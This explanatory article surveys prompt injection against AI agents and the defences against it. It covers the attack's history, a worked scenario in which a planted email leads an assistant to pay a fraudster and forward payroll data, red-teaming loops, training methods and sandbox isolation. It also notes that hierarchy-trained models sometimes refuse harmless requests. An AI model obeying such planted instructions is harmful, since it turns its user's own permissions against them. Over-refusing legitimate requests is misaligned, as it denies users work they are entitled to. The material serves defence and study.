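# Securing AI systems that process untrusted content: sandboxes, permissions and hardening after release

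## How untrusted content can take control of an AI system

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so the text it produces causes actions such as reading a file, sending a message or running a command. Agents work with their users' permissions, but much of what they read is untrusted content, which someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered. Examples include web pages, shared documents, incoming email and software libraries. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. No known method makes a model reliably ignore such text, and the people who build and study agents disagree about which part of the system should provide security.

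### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes an agent's loop in six steps, two of them optional. The model first receives the user's request and a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the job and its rules. Some agents then fetch related documents from a database, and some write out a plan. Next, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and the values to pass to it (for example, a mail-search function and today's date). Ordinary software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model computes its next output. The loop then starts again.

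OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that the prompt grows with the conversation and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A sentence from the third tool result is therefore still part of the input when the model produces its fortieth action, unless the software has trimmed it.

The software joins the system prompt, the request and every tool result into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers put markers between the parts to show which is which, but the markers are also text. Wang and colleagues observe that the model still processes everything as one sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside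 a model there is "only ever 'next token'". Training can teach a model to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others, but this is only a tendency, which an attacker can try to overcome.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he told GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an order to ignore the directions above and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain trick directions. The next day, Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a user's input runs as a database command.

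Willison traced the problem to developers building products on GPT-3 that joined their own instructions and the user's text into one string. One variant of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, but injections placed in its input field still worked. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat many older kinds of exploit but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

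In these early cases the attacker typed the hostile text straight into the product, which is called direct prompt injection. The results were often just embarrassing. Users got one recruitment company's Twitter bot to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

The attack becomes more serious when the attacker and the user are different people. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for hostile text that arrives in content the model reads while working. The attacker needs no access to the victim's assistant and only has to leave text where the assistant will find it. The paper lists several routes:

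- a web page or social media post that a search will retrieve, perhaps with some search-engine optimisation to help it along;
- a code repository from which a programming assistant draws;
- an email to someone whose mail client has a model built in;
- a snippet on the attacker's website that the user copies and pastes into a chatbot.

Malicious instructions can work even when people cannot see them. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, could read the page open in the user's browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that hidden instructions on the page affected it. They also reported that an attacker might not have to script an attack in detail, because a model given only a goal would sometimes work out the steps. Their evidence was qualitative, consisting of demonstrations on early 2023 systems and on applications they built themselves, so it showed that the attack was possible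 but gave little indication of how often it would work. Greshake and colleagues also forecast attacks in which an assistant would read a hostile email, look up personal data and send it off, and worms that would spread as one assistant emailed the hostile text to the next.

### What the attacker controls, and what is at stake

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the defender wants to protect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out the version now standard in this literature. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defences work, and can try repeatedly, adjusting the text each time. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. The attacker cannot reach the model's weights (the numbers set during training)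 or the software that enforces rules around the model. The threat model also treats the system prompt and the user's own request as trustworthy.

Assuming that the attacker knows the defences is an old rule in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that a protection mechanism should not depend on the ignorance of attackers, partly because nobody can keep a widely distributed system secret. Assuming that the user's request can be trusted is less safe. When a user pastes in a stranger's text, any instructions in it arrive as if the user had written them, and a label on the channel will not reveal their real source. Narisetty and colleagues also count the outputs of other agents and the agent's own saved memory as untrusted, along with web pages, files and mail.

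An attack can compromise the integrity of an agent's actions or the confidentiality of the data it can reach. Integrity means that the agent sends, deletes, buys and writes only what its user would want. Security specialists usually add availability, meaning that the system keeps working for its users, but it matters less here. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers and classed 30 as targeting integrity and only four as targeting confidentiality. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), however, reports that the attacks the company sees against ChatGPT most often try to take secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. These findings are compatible because a count of papers measures what interests researchers, and because an attacker who steals data through an agent has to make that agent take an unwanted action.

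OpenAI also analyses attacks using two terms from traditional security engineering, source and sink. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both. An agent that reads hostile web pages but can only show its user a summary has a source but hardly any sink, although the summary may still mislead the user. Some sinks look harmless, such as following a link. A web address can contain data, and opening the address sends that data to whoever runs the server.

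### One planted email

Suppose the owner of a small design studio asks an AI assistant to summarise today's email and pay the printer's invoice. The assistant can read the mailbox, send mail, open links and make payments from the studio's bank account. The day's thirty messages include a real invoice from the printer for £1,840.

One of the other messages is from an attacker posing as the printer. The attacker thanks the studio for its business, says the printer has changed banks and gives a new account number. Further down, the attacker writes that any assistant handling the invoice is authorised to complete the supplier check by forwarding the studio's latest payroll email to an address listed below. The attack then runs as follows.

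1. The message arrives. The attacker needed the studio's email address and a guess about its suppliers.
2. The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, and the software places all thirty messages in the context, next to the owner's request.
3. The model produces its next tool calls. If the injection works, one call pays £1,840 to the new account and another forwards the payroll email.
4. The software executes both calls. Both are well formed, and both use permissions that the owner gave the assistant.
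5. The attacker receives the money and the payroll data. The owner receives a tidy summary of the day's mail, which mentions that the printer's invoice is now settled.

The mailbox is the source here, and the payment tool and outgoing mail are the sinks. The attacker did not steal a password or exploit a bug in the bank's software or the mail program.

The planted message's instruction to forward the payroll email has nothing to do with the owner's request, and a model that treated incoming mail purely as information would not follow it. But the account number is information, and the assistant has to get one from somewhere to pay the invoice. It could therefore ignore every instruction in the mailbox and still pay the wrong account. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent, because the right action depends on what the agent finds while working. They criticise existing benchmarks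 for mostly leaving these tasks out, which makes defences that discard what the agent reads look better than they are.

Real planted messages can be at least this plausible. OpenAI reproduces one from 2025 that outside security researchers had reported to the company. It reads like a colleague's follow-up note about a restructuring and lists routine tasks such as finalising job descriptions and checking a budget. It also asks for an employee's name and address to be extracted, and says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the message worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process. OpenAI concludes that a filter in front of the model usually misses messages like this because it would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed.

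That 50% is an attack success rate, the usual measure in this field. It can mean the share of individual attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, or the share of attacked tasks in which at least one attempt does, which can be much higher. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, under adaptive attack in coding environments: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rate climbs more slowly, presumably because some of the test scenarios are much harder to break than others. But an attacker can easily send a hundred emails, so the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from someone who keeps trying.

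### Text that persuades and code that runs

In the studio example, the attacker's words have an effect only if the model turns them into tool calls, and then only through the tools the assistant has. Hostile code is a different problem. Suppose the assistant can also run commands, the invoice comes in an unusual file format, and the assistant downloads a converter that the attacker wrote. Once the converter starts, it is an ordinary program with whatever access the operating system allows it. It could read saved passwords and send them away without the model producing any suspicious output.

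An attack on the model can become an attack on the machine, as when a planted sentence gets a coding agent to install a malicious package. Greshake and colleagues compare processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, since the text can steer whatever the application does next. That is a fair comparison for how much harm is possible, but the two attacks need different defences. Training a model to refuse planted requests does not protect against an attack through a library that it had good reason to install. A sandbox, in which the operating system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) limits the files, network and processes a program can reach, may well contain the converter. It will not stop the £1,840 payment, because that goes through a tool the owner meant the assistant to have.

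### Older ideas about misused authority

Computer security calls the studio's problem a confused deputy, a term that predates language models. It comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a system directory and had permission to write files there so that it could keep statistics on its own use. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

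Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. He recommended capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a token for the output file, but would have had no token for the billing file and so could not have directed the compiler to it.

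The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds its owner's authority to pay while the attacker supplies the account number. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* takes up this comparison and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". It argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy but nobody can repair the model, so developers should try to reduce the risk and its impact, and should reconsider the project if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This is persuasive about the model alone. But Hardy proposed changing what the surrounding system passed to the compiler, rather than making the compiler a better judge of file names, and people who build agents can still make that kind of change.

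Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Summarising email requires permission to read it, and settling an invoice requires permission to pay. Neither task requires permission to send mail or open links. If the studio's assistant had lacked both permissions, the payroll half of the attack would have failed whatever the model produced. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do under an attacker's full control, and least privilege is the main way to reduce it.

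The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Agents have trouble meeting this requirement because the payment call comes from the model, and nothing in the call shows whether the owner's words or the attacker's led to it.

A reference monitor does the checking. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, described a mechanism that compares each reference to data or programs with a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. One commercial operating system of the time failed the size requirement because its supervisor program and supporting software together contained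 between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. For the studio, a reference monitor might be a few dozen lines of code between the model and the payment tool that refuse payments to any account the owner has not already approved.

However, a monitor is only as effective as its policy. Tymshare's operating system checked the compiler's request and allowed it. Someone has to write rules that allow the printer's invoice and block the attacker's. When the printer does change banks, the short list of approved accounts will block a payment the owner wants.

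### Four views on where the safeguard belongs

One view is that developers should filter what the model reads and train it to resist planted instructions. Another is that they should run the agent in a sandbox, so that a deceived model or a hostile program can reach little. A third is that they should keep untrusted text away from decisions, either by preventing the component that chooses actions from reading untrusted text such as email, or by using information-flow control (labels on data that record its origin and secrecy) to block dangerous combinations. The fourth is that they should assume the agent will sometimes serve an attacker and limit what it may do, with narrow permissions, caps on amounts and a person's approval for the most important actions.

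Most developers combine these defenses. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to extract data from ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. For the rest, it built Safe Url, a check that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. The small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox. The dispute is over which defense must still work when the others fail, and how much of the assistant's usefulness its owner should give up to ensure that it does.

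## The case for training models to resist and filtering what they read

The attacker's message and the printer's real invoice look much alike to software outside the model, because both arrive by email, carry the printer's name and could lead to a payment. A careful bookkeeper would find it odd that a supplier who has just changed banks also wants the payroll records, and would call the printer before paying. That judgement depends on what the messages mean and what the owner asked for, and the model is the only part of the agent that processes both. People who hold this view conclude that developers should work first on the model's judgement and use filters to keep cruder attacks away from it.

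### The comparison with social engineering

In its March 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which fraudsters manipulate people. Early attackers could plant a direct order in a Wikipedia article, and models that had never been trained on hostile pages often obeyed it. As models became less vulnerable to direct orders, attackers turned to cover stories. OpenAI likens an agent to a customer-service worker who acts for an employer but deals with outsiders, some of whom lie about missing refunds or make threats. The company expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist such pressure better than a person.

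The post cautions that using such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective. A company that processes millions of emails may well choose a smaller and cheaper one. OpenAI also points out that employers cap the refunds a worker can give because they expect some of the lies to succeed. So the comparison supports limits on what the agent may do at least as much as it supports training.

Attacks on AI models also differ in scale from fraud against people. A fraudster who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, but all the users of an AI product may rely on copies of the same model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) worry most about universal attacks, which an attacker can build once and use on many people. Copying also helps the defender, since a developer can replace every copy with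 a better-trained model in a single update.

Training also leaves the agent's tools alone, so a better-trained assistant keeps its access to mail, links and the bank. Earlier research had found that training on attacks tends to make models slightly worse at ordinary work, but Shi and colleagues report that they trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks without noticeable losses elsewhere. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5-Mini similar training and found a small decline. Its scores on science and mathematics tests held steady, but its win rate in chat comparisons against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

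Newer models tend to resist injection better, but this trend depends on developers continuing to train them specifically against it. Shi and colleagues have run their attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. General ability improved dramatically over that time, but resistance to injection did not keep pace. Some models that followed instructions better were easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

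### Teaching a model whose instructions count

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) places prompt injection in a long line of attacks on systems that send commands and data over the same channel. Early telephone switches treated a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line as a signal that the caller had hung up. Callers learned to produce the tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box to call for free. Moving control signals to a separate channel stopped this trick. StruQ tries to separate commands from data in a similar way for language models.

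In StruQ, the application passes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data separately to a front end, an ordinary program that joins them with reserved delimiters. The front end also deletes text in the data that could pass for a delimiter. Otherwise, an attacker could write a fake answer to the developer's request, then a fake delimiter and a new instruction, and the model might treat the first task as finished. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on ordinary requests and on requests with an extra instruction hidden in the data. In every case the target output answered only the developer's instruction. The two channels still merge at the model's input, and the paper describes StruQ as "not yet fully secure".

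An agent needs more than two levels of priority, because it takes instructions from both a developer and a user and also reads material from strangers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. They compared existing models to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full control of the machine.

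"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training data. For lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to write the same poem. For instructions that did not fit, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. They also trained a separate model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the target model. The finished model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

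OpenAI has since added a level for developers, between system and user. Guo and colleagues define the current ranking precisely. Number the roles from the top, and write $R_k$ for the responses that obey role $k$. Write $A_k$ for the responses that remain acceptable after the first $k$ roles, so that $A_0$ contains everything the model could output. Then

$$A_k = A_{k-1} \cap R_k,$$

unless no response belongs to both sets, in which case $A_k = A_{k-1}$.

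The model should follow an instruction if some response can satisfy it along with everything ranked above it, and otherwise ignore it. This rule settles direct clashes, such as a user asking for a PIN that the system message marks as secret. It helps less in the studio, where the assistant could summarise the mail, pay the invoice and also forward the payroll email. On a literal reading of the rule, the planted request is compatible with the owner's, so the assistant should honour it.

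Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating requests unrelated to the task as misaligned, and by assuming that every instruction in a web page or tool result is misaligned too. That assumption is too strict for much real work. For example, they say themselves that a browsing agent should follow the instruction in a link reading "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score".

To create training tasks, Guo and colleagues paired simple high-priority rules with short programs that check whether a response obeys them. An attacker model without safety guardrails drafted a message that conflicted with the rule, tried it on the model in training, and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training received a reward when its response passed the check.

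A model could earn many of those rewards by refusing anything that mentions a password. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on a set of safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, so an evaluation that measured only robustness would have ranked the less helpful model higher.

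*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that hierarchy training also gives attackers a reason to forge privileged labels, because the trained model gives more influence to any text that carries one. One defense is instructional segment embedding, a 2024 method that adds a learned signal for the sender's rank to each token's internal representation. An attacker cannot type that signal into an email.

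### Preferring the user's answer to the attacker's

StruQ trains a model to make the right answer more likely. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this has little effect on the probability of the wrong answer. In a classifier with two categories, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce $10^{50}$ different ten-token outputs, so making one more likely barely changes the probability of any other, including the one the attacker wants.

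SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big)$$

where

- $x$ is the whole input, with an injection inside the data;
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer, which obeys the user (or whoever wrote the legitimate instruction);
- $y_l$ is the rejected answer, which obeys the injection;
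- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ for input $x$;
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training;
- $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the change that training has made to the log-probability of answer $y$;
- $\beta$ is a positive constant, here 0.1, which sets how much a change relative to the frozen copy counts;
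- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start the two models are identical, so $d$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 20 and leaves that of the preferred answer unchanged. The input to $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, and the loss drops to about 0.13. Further reductions in log-probability lower the loss by less and less, so training puts little pressure on the model to move far from the frozen copy. A loss that just subtracted one log-probability from the other would not level off in this way, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to produce incoherent text.

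Building the examples requires no human judgement. SecAlign takes one task from a public dataset, such as writing a function that tests whether a number is prime, and appends the question from another, such as whether dinosaurs exist. The code is the preferred answer, and a sentence about extinct dinosaurs is the rejected one. About 90% of the examples take this form, and the rest add a fake completed answer before the injection. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the rejected answer was about −140 after StruQ's training and about −300 after SecAlign's, with no harm to the preferred answers.

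The method worked against most of the attacks in the original paper, although *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later reported ways to break fine-tuned defences of this kind. Its training examples also limit what it can teach, because each injected question comes from a randomly chosen task and is almost never related to the user's request. A model can learn from such examples to leave the payroll email alone, but they give it no reason to doubt the new account number.

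Later researchers have combined these methods. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained with SecAlign's preference pairs, StruQ's delimiters, and segment embeddings to handle more than four instruction levels. It also cites evidence that attackers can override the hierarchies in released models by claiming authority or expertise, a weakness that a social-engineering account would predict.

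### Marking and scanning untrusted text

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change what it reads. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text so that its origin stays visible. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, software scatters control tokens through the retrieved text and adds an instruction not to trust orders found among them. An attacker can fake the end of a quotation by typing a closing quotation mark, but tokens spread through the whole text leave no single boundary to fake. Other versions re-encode the text. All of them still depend on the model treating the marked text as untrusted.

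Shi and colleagues compared spotlighting with three other changes to the prompt. They gave the model examples of injections, had another model paraphrase the retrieved text, and placed a warning after that text not to reveal private information. The warning worked much better than the rest. Its position seems to explain much of the difference, since the examples came before the untrusted text and helped only a little. But the warning doesn't distinguish legitimate disclosures from leaks, so the assistant may refuse when its owner asks it to send the payroll email to the studio's accountant.

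Scanners try to recognise an attack and then block or remove it. They differ in what they examine:

- A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It can catch the strings of near-gibberish that some automated attacks produce, but a well-written email passes.
- A retrieved-data classifier compares the untrusted text with the agent's response, and raises an alarm if the response seems to obey the text.
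- A user-instruction classifier sees the user's request and the agent's response with the untrusted text removed, and raises an alarm if the request does not explain the response.
- A probe reads the model's internal activity while it processes the text. One kind tracks attention, a measure of which earlier tokens are influencing the output, and looks for a shift away from the user's instruction.

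In the studio, a user-instruction classifier should flag the forwarded payroll email, since the owner didn't ask for anything like it. It would probably pass the £1,840 payment, because the owner did ask the assistant to pay the printer and the classifier has no information about where the account number came from.

Scanning early has a clear advantage because injected text usually stays in the context. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, found that in undefended four-step tasks, injections that arrived in the first step succeeded about four times as often as those in the second. A scanner also works with many models, and a developer can retrain it without changing the agent.

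Google uses this approach in its office products. Before processing the files in a request, Gemini checks them for suspicious links or prompts. If only some of the material looks suspicious, Gemini excludes that part and shows users a notice that it did so for security reasons.

The notice matters because scanners miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. Wen and colleagues list evasion and false alarms as the main weaknesses of detection. Shi and colleagues set their perplexity filter to flag 1% of harmless text and considered even that rate high. At that rate, with thirty messages a day, the studio would lose about two genuine emails a week, possibly including the invoice.

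### Attacking the model before strangers do

Models and scanners both need examples of attacks, and a fixed collection becomes outdated as attackers change their methods, so developers now generate new attacks continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the fullest description of this process, as applied to the agent in the company's Atlas browser.

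1. An attacker model drafts an injection, for example an email to leave in a user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model revises the draft and tries again several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes it better at producing attacks that succeed.
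4. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently beat it, and ships that version to users.

In one test, the attacker model planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that neither human testers nor outside reports had identified. The company has an advantage over real attackers because it can see reasoning that it hides from the public. It can also add real attacks to the loop and use the results to improve both the model and its monitoring.

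OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-Red, in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), the company trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6, and says that GPT-5.6 became "highly resistant to GPT‑Red's attacks". This is limited evidence, because GPT-Red also wrote the attacks used in training. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, to prevent outsiders from using its attack skills.

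Shi and colleagues describe a similar process that Google DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5. They first generated a wide range of conversations with different tools and different private data, then ran automated attacks and kept thousands of injections that worked. They produced a safe response to each injection by adding the warning described above, and used the user-instruction classifier to discard any response that still obeyed the attacker. They then trained the model on these responses without the warning. They kept some tools out of the training data to test whether the resistance carried over to new tools. On average it did, although one type of attack still succeeded almost every time against the held-out calendar tool.

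Google continues to retrain the classifiers that protect its Workspace products, which include Gmail and Docs. daily.dev, a site that summarises technical posts, reports that Google generates synthetic examples from newly discovered attacks for this retraining. Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore injected instructions, and uses fixed rules alongside both defences.

### What the developers concede

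None of these companies claims that the loop will end. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise says that engineers do not solve this problem once and move on. OpenAI's March 2026 post says that filters usually miss fully developed attacks.

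The companies do claim that they can make attacks more expensive. This is worth having, since Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. A higher cost should deter people who send the same crude message to thousands of inboxes, but it matters less to someone who wants one company's payroll data and can afford to keep trying. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against their hardened version of GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and rose as training continued.

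It is harder to say how well a model is protected against unfamiliar attacks. Shi and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack algorithms, and they acknowledge that any protection against unknown methods is "unquantifiable".

OpenAI's advice to Atlas users also seems to weaken the claim that training has no downside for users. The company recommends that they keep the agent logged out of websites when a task does not need an account, check its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as asking it to review their email and take whatever action is needed. An assistant that could handle broad requests safely would be more useful, but users who follow this advice do without one for now.

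Shi and colleagues think training is necessary but write that developers should never rely on it alone. They also want defences at every layer of the system, from the application down to the hardware.

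## The case for isolating the machine the agent runs on

In May 2026, engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *How we contain Claude across products*. It sorts defences by whether they act on the model or on the agent's environment, meaning the files, network connections and other programs within the agent's reach. Training, system prompts and classifiers act on the model, and because a model's output is probabilistic, they influence only what the agent tends to do. The environment limits what the agent can do. It advises developers to set that limit before working on the model's behaviour.

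Credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens, are the clearest example of why isolation helps. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there. This holds whether an attacker planted an instruction, a user was careless, or the model found a creative route to its goal. A classifier would have to recognise each of these cases, and it has nothing unusual to detect when a user pastes in the instructions.

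The engineers report that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in only about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. But they expect the possible damage to keep growing as users give agents more access. They also observe that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

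In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from network engineering. They argue that a manipulated agent cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the rules on itself. They propose enforcing the rules at a point that all the agent's traffic must pass through and that the agent cannot alter.

### What an attacker would have to break

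To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a kernel bug can usually escape any limit the kernel enforces. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel a hostile program can reach.

A process sandbox runs the program on the user's ordinary system while the kernel enforces a policy on it. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework checks the program's file and network access against a profile. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the program in its own namespaces, which are private views of the system that can leave out most of the real files and the network. A system-call filter can also block whole categories of requests to the kernel. The limits carry over to any program that the first one starts, which matters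 because install scripts often launch several. To escape, an attacker needs either a gap in the policy or a bug in the kernel.

Containers package a program with its own files and rely on the same Linux namespaces. They also share the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a design for running agents on server clusters, warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to let a program escape. Anthropic's developer guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent".

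gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is itself an ordinary program, running in user space (that is, without the real kernel's privileges), and it handles most system calls without involving the real one. An attacker would have to exploit gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. gVisor also confines itself with standard Linux isolation, as *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) describes, so breaking its kernel still leaves the attacker inside another sandbox.

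A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate the machine from the host. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine, and must break the hypervisor or the software that imitates disks and network cards to go further. A microVM removes most of those imitated devices. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, according to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), which brings it closer to Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse a security mechanism completely. But Firecracker depends on KVM, the Linux kernel's virtualisation module, so the isolation relies on more code than those 50,000 lines.

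The ranking of these methods is not settled. In the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation. But in its deployment guide, Anthropic gives gVisor and virtual machines the same rating and warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker than a microVM, because the answer depends on the threat model.

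Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. Firecracker can boot a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds, but that excludes starting a container inside it. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the full startup at 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, 0.68 for gVisor and 0.57 for Docker, the most common container software. These figures deserve some caution because the paper promotes a competing product, Edera. A two-second wait hardly matters once per session, but it matters more if every command gets a new sandbox, since *Sandlock* (2026) gives a 50-millisecond Python call as a typical job. Operators can avoid much of this delay by starting a pool of sandboxes in advance.

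gVisor's running cost depends on the work. Anthropic's deployment guide gives almost no slowdown for pure calculation, about a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 for programs that constantly open and close files. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports a cost of 2–5 milliseconds per new connection and 20–40% on sequential file reads. This made little difference there because the agents spent 500–3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model response. A coding agent that compiles a large project would notice gVisor much more.

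| Isolation | Host kernel surface exposed | Start-up cost | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Every system call that the policy and filter allow | Very low; *Sandlock* aims for under 10 ms | Uses the tools and files already on the machine, though some tools fail |
| Container | Every system call that the filter allows | 0.57 s for Docker | Needs an image (a packaged set of files) and network settings |
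| gVisor | A small part, behind gVisor's own kernel | 0.68 s | Runs container images, but slows heavy file work and can break build tools |
| MicroVM | No direct access; the hypervisor and KVM stand between | Under 125 ms to boot, 2.4 s with a container | Needs virtualisation support, a guest kernel and explicit file sharing |

### Files, connections and credentials

An agent in a completely sealed machine could do very little for its user. It needs access to some of the user's files and usually to the network, and the security of the sandbox depends heavily on how tightly that access is restricted.

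A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, offers three mount modes. Read-only suits an agent that only needs to analyse files. Read-write lets the agent edit and delete them, and read-write-no-delete allows only editing. An agent with write access can presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense, so the no-delete mode protects mainly against accidental deletion. Even read-only access can expose passwords and keys, because project folders often contain them in configuration files. An overlay instead stores the agent's changes in a separate layer until a person inspects them and applies or discards them.

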